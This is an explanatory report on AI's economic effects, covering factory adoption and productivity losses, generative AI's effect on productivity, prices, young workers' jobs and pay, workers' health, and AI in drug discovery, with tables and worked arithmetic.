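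AI also inspects products. A camera photographs each weld, casting or circuit board, and a neural network trained on labelled pictures flags the faulty ones. A change in lighting can cause false alarms. Other systems adjust settings such as the pressure in a moulding machine to reduce scrap, or forecast electricity use so that a plant can run its most energy-intensive machines off-peak.

Training such a system is expensive, but using it on one more item costs very little. Training that costs $200,000 adds $2 to the cost of each item in a run of 100,000 and 2 cents in a run of 10 million. Large plants that make the same thing all day, such as steel or paper mills, therefore have the most obvious reason to buy one. In Europe, though, drug and electronics makers have been the first to adopt them, while food, textile and metal producers lag.

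One of the few published results for a single use of AI comes from a chip maker. Measuring chip quality during etching required tools that cost millions of dollars and could take several days, so the company wanted a model to estimate it. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes a set of IBM software tools, reports that researchers trained an accurate neural network and used it to improve a small decision tree, a chain of simple questions that engineers could read. The tree linked quality to certain pressures and acid concentrations and to the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers that met the specification rose by 1.3%.

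A plant making 10,000 good wafers a month would make another 130 with nearly the same materials and labour. The researchers who developed the method reported this figure, so it deserves less trust than an outside measurement. The gain also depended on an engineer who understood the model's output and could act on it.

Improving one production step does not necessarily raise a factory's output. If the etching machines produce more good wafers but the next machine is already running at full speed, output stays the same. McElheran and colleagues note that Tesla admitted automation problems had held up production of its Model 3 car. To find out whether AI benefits manufacturers, researchers need to look at whole plants.

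### How many factories use AI

In 2021 the US Census Bureau asked plant managers about AI in a compulsory survey that McElheran and colleagues helped design. It covered six activities, such as maintenance and quality control, and specific technologies, such as machine vision. In a sample of roughly 28,500 plants, weighted to represent the whole sector, 22.8% used AI in any form and 12.6% used one of the specific technologies. On average, AI covered about 8% of a plant's production.

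About 91% of plants already stored at least some information digitally, and 65% used predictive analytics, which uses statistical models to forecast from past data. Managers named cost most often as a barrier (43%), followed by the lack of a suitable use (28%) and of AI expertise (12%). Hardly any named uncertainty about regulation.

More recent surveys give lower figures because they ask a different question. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. CBS News reported that the share of manufacturers saying yes rose from 4% in early 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, an analysis by the software company Digit, puts the share at 13.9% in February 2026.

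Part of the latest increase comes from a change in the survey's wording. Until late 2025 the survey asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. A factory now counts as a user if its sales office writes emails with a chatbot. The economist Nathan Goldschlag found that the share for all industries was 10% in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that businesses use AI mostly for sales, marketing and strategy, and less often for production.

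Large manufacturers are further ahead, but most were not using AI across a whole facility by 2025. Holmes (2026), in *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, cites a Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large companies, in which 29% said they used AI or machine learning across a facility or a network of facilities.

### The size of the early loss

Economists had reason to expect AI to lower productivity at first. In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues described a *productivity J-curve*, in which productivity dips after a firm adopts a major new technology and later rises above its old level. The firm has to train staff, collect data and redesign its work before it benefits from the technology.

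Suppose 100 people make 1,000 parts a week, and five of them spend a year labelling pictures of faulty parts and planning a new layout. Weekly output falls to 950 parts, so output per worker falls by 5%. The firm has gained a trained system and a better plan, but the productivity statistics count neither as output. If the 100 people later make 1,080 parts a week, the statistics show a sudden gain, although part of it came from the work done the year before.

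The dip in this example is partly an accounting problem, because the five people were producing something useful. McElheran, Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined whether adopters also suffered real disruption. They scored each plant by how many kinds of AI it used and compared plants by that score.

Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on AI use had about 10% more value added, mostly because large plants use more AI. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for size and industry. After they also controlled for management, age and the value of buildings and machinery, the plants with the higher score had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP), an estimate that was only just statistically significant.

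A second comparison produced a similar result. McElheran and colleagues followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, assuming that practically none had used AI in 2012. They compared each firm with its own past, which removes the effect of fixed differences between firms, such as a good location. An AI-use score one standard deviation higher was associated with a productivity loss of about 1.9%.

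McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, so the loss probably does not come from struggling plants turning to AI. The more familiar worry is that well-run plants adopt new technology first, which would hide losses. A loss of 1% to 2% therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a typical adopter.

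### Why the 44% loss is not typical

McElheran and colleagues also report a loss of about 44%, estimated with an instrumental variable based on the survey question about barriers to AI. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier had slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and about 6% lower output per worker.

Dividing the gap in output by the gap in AI gives −0.064 / 0.083 = −0.77 in logs, which is a 54% fall in output per worker for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI. Allowing for capital as well gives a 44% fall in TFP, with a very wide 95% range of about 13% to 65%.

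The calculation multiplies a gap of 6%, and any error in it, by twelve. If the two groups of plants differed by even 1% for some other reason, the estimate would move by about 12 log points. An obvious possible reason is that managers who have never seriously considered AI are unlikely to complain about lacking experts, and their plants may be less productive anyway.

The researchers tested for this in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with only one plant, two groups where the survey answer had no link to AI use. If the answer reflected some other weakness, it should still have predicted low output there. They found no significant gap in either group. This supports their method, but the test is weak because the margins of error are wide enough to include a gap of 6%.

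Even if the 44% estimate is right, it applies to about 3% of plants. These are the marginal adopters, which used AI more intensively only because their managers saw no shortage of expertise. They were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalised, so they probably had little good data for training, and 48% less likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters. Plants that expected large benefits would have hired the experts they needed, so the instrument cannot measure AI's effect on them. When the researchers measured AI use by a different survey answer, that AI was widely used at the plant, they found no loss.

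The estimate has also changed between versions of the research. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, based on an earlier draft, gives a loss of around 60 percentage points. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

### What goes wrong at first

Some losses occur while an AI system learns to control a machine, because it may have to try many settings to find the best one, and the bad ones waste material. The rest of the factory also has to adjust. If one step speeds up, the next may need a robot to keep pace, and a manager who doesn't yet trust the system may keep the old line running as a backup.

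McElheran and colleagues found signs of this disruption at the marginal adopters. With one standard deviation more AI, stocks of half-finished goods grew by an extra $2.9 million, compared with average growth of $445,000. The number of robots rose by about half, while employment fell by about 43%. These estimates come from the same instrument as the 44% loss, so they are just as uncertain. But they suggest that factories were reorganising their work as well as installing software.

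The growth in half-finished goods is revealing because many American factories try to keep such stocks low as part of *lean production*, a method that came from Toyota. With few spare parts between machines, a fault quickly stops the next step, and people have to fix its cause. Lean factories depend on shop-floor workers to notice problems. In one car plant, workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to improve the same job on other shifts.

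AI seems to have displaced some structured management routines at plants that were at least 25 years old. Their score for structured management fell by 0.83 standard deviations when AI use rose by one standard deviation. Fewer ordinary employees reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. Younger plants showed no such decline.

An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), which the Census Bureau posted in April, attributes about one-third of the older plants' loss to worse management, while the December version attributes about half. The later figure comes from dividing a 32% loss from worse management by a total loss of 68%. But percentage losses of this size can't simply be added, because each applies to what the previous one left. In logs, which can be added, the management effect is 0.40 out of 1.13, or 35%, so one-third is the better figure and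 most of the loss has some other cause.

Holmes argues that companies should consult operators and maintenance staff before buying an AI system, because removing experienced people can weaken judgement in the factory. The decline in older plants' routines is consistent with this, but McElheran and colleagues did not test whether consultation prevents the decline.

### Which firms grew later

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra 0.8% growth in employment, 0.5% in sales and 0.3% in output per worker. Manufacturing employment fell by 1.5% during this time.

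The gains were larger for young firms. McElheran and colleagues report about 2% more growth in output per worker for younger businesses, but in their equation this figure applies to a one-year-old firm. The table uses the same equations to calculate the effect of one standard deviation more AI at other ages.

| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012–17 | Extra sales growth, 2017–21 | Extra growth in output per worker, 2017–21 |
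|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.9% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +1.2% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | −0.2% | 0.0% |

Young firms had almost no early loss, while the oldest firms recovered very little. The average firm in the sample, at 25 years old, had extra growth of 0.3% by 2021, which made up only about a sixth of its earlier loss. This comparison is rough because the first column allows for capital and the last does not. McElheran and colleagues could not tell whether or when the typical adopter had a net gain.

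The later gains are also less certain than the early losses. The estimates include only firms that survived until 2021, so if AI pushed some weak firms out of business, the worst results are missing. Firms that adopted AI early may have been more ambitious and would have grown faster than other firms even without it. The pandemic disrupted the last two years of the period.

Firms that wanted to grow by entering new markets or launching new products had smaller early losses, but firms that competed on low prices did not. One explanation is that a growing firm can spread the cost of its AI over more sales.

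Firms with several plants may recover part of the loss at their other plants. McElheran and colleagues estimate that output per worker was about 40% higher at plants without AI if other plants in the same firm used it. A model trained in one factory can help another, but 40% seems too large an effect for software that the second plant isn't using. Firms may also have moved orders to their other plants while they reorganised the ones adopting AI.

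### Prices, pay and newer evidence

A factory whose productivity falls has no gain to share. If input prices stay the same, a 1.33% fall in total factor productivity (TFP) raises its cost per unit by about 1.3%. Profits at the marginal adopters fell by about $11 million, roughly the average plant's annual profit, so owners seem to have taken much of the loss.

These data, like the old censuses behind the electrification studies, record output in dollars but not the prices customers paid, so a plant that used AI to cut its costs and then its prices could look less productive. Some of the measured loss could therefore reflect lower prices for buyers, though the build-up of unfinished goods suggests that much of it was real. Researchers can observe prices when they compare whole industries, but they can't then isolate what happened in the factories that adopted AI.

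At older plants, wages and employment fell as AI use rose. The researchers did not follow individual workers, so they can't tell whether people took pay cuts or better-paid workers left. They also had no data on health. Some AI systems could prevent injuries by stopping a machine when a person comes too close. Additional robots could have the mixed effects on safety that other researchers have found.

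Their performance data end in 2022, before most companies had access to generative AI, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Brynjolfsson thinks the American economy as a whole is now entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Broader surveys of companies give less reason for confidence so far.

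*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no meaningful productivity gains among America's largest listed companies. It suggests that other bottlenecks may cancel out the time saved on particular tasks, or that firms have not yet adjusted their staffing. AI may also suit some industries better than others, which could help explain why European electronics firms are ahead of textile mills. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) describes how well AI fits an industry as largely outside a single firm's control.

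Job losses also remain rare. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau study of all industries, reports that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI in the winter of 2025–26. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, whereas employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

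## AI across the economy since 2022: prices, pay and workers' health

Offices have taken up AI faster than factories. By the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% of all American businesses used it, according to TechInformed. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the interest has been in generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images. These tools speed up many kinds of office work. So far they have had much less effect on national productivity, prices and pay, and there is little evidence about their effects on health.

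### Gains on tasks and gains in the national statistics

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, put the usual productivity gain from generative AI on a single task at 15% to 50%. There are exceptions, such as a 2025 randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced programmers 19% less productive.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), uses national statistics to look for these gains. The paper is by staff economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, who did most of the analysis in June 2026. They conclude that AI's effect on productivity growth has been small so far. American productivity growth has picked up, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects later.

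Regional Federal Reserve banks have reached similar conclusions. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity gain since late 2022. Industries that adopted more AI grew faster, but this explains little of the national increase. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, see no strong evidence of a lasting boom, though they note that signals were just as mixed before productivity took off in the 1990s. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, is more optimistic. He changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the national figures, which he reads as the first sign of gains from AI.

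A small national effect is about what one would expect from how people use the tools. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve review, says that more than 40% of American workers used AI at work by early 2026 but only about 10% used it every day. If those daily users do a quarter of their work 30% faster, each produces about 6% more, which adds 0.6% to national output per worker, or 0.2% a year over three years. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

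Companies may also overestimate their gains from AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported higher productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

### Why 180% more coding became 30% more software

In software, we can see where some of the gain disappears because programmers record each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

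The table shows how much the average developer's output rose after they adopted three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a finished version for users.

| Stage | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
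| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, and releases by 30%. The two figures are not quite comparable because the first includes the effect of agents working alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that these agents cannot release software, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. Without them, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

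The researchers blame the stages that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding when a product is ready. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra reviewing, and a high one would mean that code could largely replace it. A simplified version with one human stage and equal weights is:

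Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is finished software, C is code and H is human effort. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If C rises from 1 to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises by 24%. Even unlimited, free code would raise Y by only 26%. Making the human stage 10% more productive as well would lift the gain from 24% to 36%, so a tool that helps reviewers would now be worth more than one that writes even more code.

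Users gained less than developers did. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more slowly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms, and more of them failed to attract even a modest audience. Some of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them.

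The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where a gain could show up as lower costs instead of more downloads. Software is also the most advanced use of generative AI, so the figures may not apply to law or accounting. Reviewing could become less of a bottleneck as AI does more of it.

### Prices in the industries that use AI most

If AI lowered costs, some of the gain should reach buyers as lower prices. Highfill and Samuels estimated that price growth in AI-intensive industries was 2.3 percentage points a year slower in 2022 and 2023, which looks like such an effect. But only 11 of the 61 private industries they compared counted as AI-intensive, and those 11 belong to five sectors: information, property and rental, professional services, company management, and education.

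The table splits price growth into the contributions of input prices and total factor productivity (TFP), using the price-accounting identity, to show where the gap came from. It uses the averages that Highfill and Samuels report. The productivity row is price growth minus the contribution of input prices, and a negative number means that rising productivity held prices down. The last column is the difference-in-differences.

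| Contribution to price growth (points a year) | AI-intensive, before 2022 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, before 2022 | Others, 2022–23 | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.28 | 2.22 | 0.49 | 1.45 | +0.98 |
| Labour | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.86 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.14 | +0.01 |
| Materials | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 1.00 | −0.19 |
| Services | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.19 |
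| Productivity (TFP) | −0.77 | −2.01 | −0.48 | +0.43 | −2.15 |
| Output price | 1.20 | 2.28 | 2.22 | 5.58 | −2.28 |

The table gives little support to the rival explanation that the 2022 jump in energy prices caused the gap, although mines, farms and factories do use much more energy than law firms. Energy costs contributed nothing to the gap, probably in part because prices fell back in 2023, and materials contributed only 0.2 points. The price jump could still have had an indirect effect if it left factories running below capacity, which would appear in the statistics as lower productivity.

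Something like that seems to have happened. Almost the whole gap comes from productivity, and about two-fifths of the productivity difference arose because TFP fell in the other industries. AI can't explain the fall in industries that hardly used it. Crediting AI with the full 2.3 points means assuming that the AI-intensive industries would otherwise have suffered the same slump, although software publishers were much less exposed to broken supply chains than car makers.

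The low use of AI in those years is a bigger problem. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, report that 5.2% of American companies used AI in 2022 and 4.4% in 2023, including those that had only tested it. In 2022, a sector needed a share of only 7.1% to rank in the top quarter. Large firms adopt AI first, so the firms using it might have made a quarter of the sales in those industries. In that case, their prices would have had to grow 9 percentage points a year more slowly than other firms' prices to produce the gap. ChatGPT was also on the market for only 13 of the 24 months in 2022 and 2023.

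The price gap remained when Highfill and Samuels ranked sectors by their use of AI in 2018, which brings in finance and drops education. It was 2.4 points, but by the same arithmetic productivity accounts for only about 0.9 points of it, and slower growth in labour costs for 1.5. If the gap were a real effect of AI, its main source should not shift so easily from productivity to labour costs.

Highfill and Samuels make no claim about cause, but they note that firms might be temporarily underpaying workers to cover the cost of AI, which would hold prices down without any gain in efficiency. The most likely explanation is that most of the gap reflects which industries did well in 2022 and 2023.

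There is better evidence that large productivity gains eventually lower prices. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) reports that producer prices rose relatively slowly in industries with unusually strong productivity growth, which sometimes coincided with new technologies. But in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the gains from AI seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand. Firms have less reason to cut prices when they use AI to improve their products than when they use it to cut costs.

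### Dearer chips and software

AI has already raised some prices. Companies are building data centres faster than suppliers can make the parts, and Carollo and colleagues report sharp price increases for goods such as memory chips. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because sellers charge for added AI features. Carollo and colleagues conclude that these increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

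According to 金融界, consumer prices for a category that includes computers, televisions and software rose by almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years. If a family spends 2% of its budget on this category, that swing of 11 percentage points adds about 0.2 points to its cost of living for the year. Since January 2025, prices in the consumer categories most exposed to data-centre demand have risen about 5 percentage points faster than in the typical category.

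The evidence on electricity is less direct. The Federal Reserve review lists power among the costs that data centres could push up, and some local governments have restricted new data centres because of their demand for electricity and water. Buyers of certain gas turbines for power stations now wait more than five years, up from two. Local power bills also depend on fuel prices and old grids, so an increase near a data centre may have other causes.

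Higher interest rates could spread the cost to people who never buy a computer, because they make mortgages more expensive. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that AI could bring faster growth, and he did not mention inflation. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, notes that many of Warsh's colleagues blame data-centre building for faster price rises, and that many supported raising interest rates further after inflation picked up in October.

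According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), lower prices from AI are possible but not yet evident. The paper also reports that the technology sector makes about 15% of American output but only 7% of what American consumers buy. Cheaper technology would therefore help households less than it would help the businesses that buy most of it, much as cheap cotton cloth did little for a Lancashire family that spent most of its money on food.

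### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

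The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and it rose by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among older workers.

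The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with the work. Basic pay hardly adjusted. One explanation is that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates bring, more easily than it can replace experience.

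The study's headline figure of 19% is not adjusted for shocks to individual firms, whereas earlier versions reported adjusted falls of 13% and then 16%. Without that adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 points in less than a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging in some ways around the pandemic. The gap shrinks after adjusting for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers did rule out some other explanations. The gap remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Rising interest rates also would not explain why the gap depends on how people use AI.

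Other American evidence is similar. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the economists Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a fall in junior employment. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on people early in their careers, but judge its effect on the whole labour market to be small and mixed. Firms surveyed by the New York Federal Reserve more often retrained than dismissed workers whose jobs AI might affect.

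### Earnings in Denmark

Studies of exposed occupations can't show whether the employers that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI. Danish data can be used to check this. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers.

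Where employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, paid for a company version and offered training, 93% of workers had used one at work, 28% used one daily, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. About 17% of users at workplaces with such initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use. These fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea of new tasks that raise demand for workers.

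Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived and found no effect on earnings or hours. Their estimates rule out average effects above 2%. They also found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations they studied, or among daily users.

Workers may still have received part of the gain. If the 19% who save an hour of a 7.4-hour day were typical of all workplaces, and everyone else saved nothing, the average saving would be about 2.6% of working time. If workers received half of that as pay, their earnings would rise by 1.3%, which is too little for the study to detect. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work, so at least part of the gain went to their employers.

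AI users who moved to a new occupation, often in IT support or office work, saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but they were too few to affect the average. People who take up new tools may be more likely to look for a better job anyway.

Employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the fall in junior hiring.

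Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss some of AI's effect on hiring. A firm may hire fewer juniors because it expects to adopt AI later, or because it sends work to a supplier that already uses it, and the comparison would count it as a non-adopter in either case. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use, while the American gap has kept growing since. The Danish results are therefore a reason to doubt that AI caused the early decline, but weak evidence about 2026.

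### Labour's share of income

Pay can hold steady while workers get a smaller share of what their industry earns. In 2022 and 2023, labour's share of the value of output fell by 0.9 percentage points a year in AI-intensive industries and rose by 0.2 points a year elsewhere, according to Highfill and Samuels. In AI-intensive industries, the share fell for workers with and without a college degree.

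Slower pay growth was part of the reason. Dividing labour's contribution to prices by its share of output gives estimated pay growth of roughly 2.7% a year in AI-intensive industries and 6.2% in the others. Consumer prices rose faster than 2.7% in both years, so workers in AI-intensive industries lost purchasing power. But restaurants, hotels and warehouses were short of staff after the pandemic and raised pay quickly, which would have produced much of the difference in pay growth even without AI.

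The fall also looks less striking over a longer period. Compared with its average from 1997 to 2021, labour's share was down by about 1.2 percentage points in AI-intensive industries and 1.1 in the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Labour's national share was already falling in the 2000s, so two years of industry data can't show that AI has sped up the decline.

Highfill and Samuels' earlier paper found that, up to 2023, AI-intensive industries shifted towards younger and less educated workers, the reverse of what the payroll data suggest. The two studies group people differently. An industry such as education employs young teaching assistants as well as office staff whose tasks a chatbot can do, so its workforce can become younger while junior office jobs disappear.

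### Workers' health

Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) followed German workers from 2000 to 2020 in a long-running household survey and compared people in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found no substantial harm to mental health or well-being. Workers in more exposed jobs, particularly those with less education, rated their own health slightly better, probably because their work became less physically demanding. When the researchers instead measured exposure by workers' own reports of their AI use, they found small declines in satisfaction with life and work.

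The results resemble those of Gihleb and colleagues for industrial robots in Germany. They may not apply in countries where workers have less protection, since robots' effects on health looked worse in the United States.

The German data also stop two years before ChatGPT. AI that inspects parts or guides a machine can spare factory workers some lifting, but chatbots don't reduce the physical strain of office work. Their effects on health are more likely to come through stress, workload or job security. In Denmark, users whose employers encouraged chatbots were more likely to say the tools had made their work more satisfying, which points mildly in the opposite direction from the German self-reports.

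AI's effects on health through income are probably still small, since average earnings have hardly changed. The evidence that losing a job shortens lives comes from people who were already employed, such as the long-serving men in Pennsylvania whose death rates rose after mass layoffs. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI, by contrast, fell mainly because employers hired fewer of them. It will take years to learn whether a delayed first job also harms their health, because few people die in their twenties.

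## AI in making and finding medicines

AI could improve health more directly by helping to find and make medicines than by raising pay. By November 2026 it had sped up the early laboratory work on some drugs, but the FDA had not approved a drug that AI discovered or designed. Most of the development time and the most expensive failures come later, when companies test a drug in people.

### From target to patient

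A drug project usually begins with a *target*, often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists test thousands of compounds to find the few that change how the target behaves, then alter those until they are potent and the body can absorb them. They test the best ones in cells and animals. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* estimates that only one or two of every 10,000 starting compounds are approved.

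Trials in people have three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people to check that it is safe and to find the right dose. In Phase II, they test it in up to several hundred patients for signs that it works. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company then applies to a regulator for approval.

The trial and review times in the table cover 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. The range for the early work comes from the review *AI in Drug Discovery*.

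| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeed | Has AI shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory tests | 3–6 years | Very few compounds | Yes, for some drugs |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% | No clear evidence |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% | No clear evidence |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% | No clear evidence |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 92% | No clear evidence |

Multiplying the four success rates gives 6.7%, so companies start human trials of about 15 drugs for each one that reaches the market.

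Companies develop the manufacturing process during the trials, so this adds little time unless something goes wrong. After approval, patients may still wait for insurers or health services to agree to pay and for doctors to start prescribing the drug. These waits are much longer in some countries than in others. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* counts 79 new medicines launched in 2025, 30 of them only in China.

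### What faster discovery would save

Suppose the early work takes 4.5 years, the middle of the range in the table, and the trials and review take 10.5.

| Scenario | Early work | Trials and review | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical drug | 4.5 years | 10.5 years | 15 years | |
| Early work takes half as long | 2.25 years | 10.5 years | 12.75 years | 15% |
| Early work takes no time | 0 | 10.5 years | 10.5 years | 30% |
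| Trials and review take half as long | 4.5 years | 5.25 years | 9.75 years | 35% |

Halving the time spent on early work on a drug saves two and a quarter years. Drugs that receive accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases, finish their trials about three years sooner than other drugs. Those drugs may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that changing the approval rules could save as much time as speeding up the early work.

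Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to a refined molecule for its lung drug rentosertib. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the usual time at four to five years. But rentosertib entered human trials in 2021, and its main Phase III results are not due until October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, an online list last updated on 18 November 2026. Those eight years are only slightly less than the 9.2-year average for the three phases.

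Clinical development also lengthened, from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), by an executive at the research company IQVIA. That increase would cancel about half the time saved by halving the early work. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9, and the gaps between trials grew by three months. The mix of drugs that finish development changes from year to year, so the rise may not last.

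AI might speed up trials by finding suitable patients or preparing the next trial before the last one ends. IQVIA is hopeful about this, though it sells trial services. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the investor Bijan Salehizadeh says companies will probably use AI for easier jobs, such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA, while the slow work of setting up hundreds of trial sites stays much the same.

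Speed alone also doesn't change the share of drugs that work. If better targets raised the Phase II success rate from 28% to 40%, the chance of approval for a drug entering trials would rise from 6.7% to 9.5%. Companies would get over 40% more medicines from the same number of drugs entering trials.

### The furthest advanced drugs

There is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug. AI can help find the target, design the molecule or predict how it will behave in the body, and companies may use the label for any of these. One count in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* found that 75 such drugs had entered trials since 2015 and that 67 were still in trials in 2023, mostly in Phases I and II. More have entered trials since then.

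| Drug | Condition | What AI did | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped to assess over 13,000 compounds | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Intismeran (Merck and Moderna) | Melanoma | Chooses tumour targets for each patient | Phase III trial met its main goals |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase III, results from late 2028 |
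| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Lung scarring | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase III, results in 2029 |

Among drugs credited to AI, zasocitinib is the closest to approval but has the weakest claim to that credit. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the pill by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and it acts on a target that researchers already knew. Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use."

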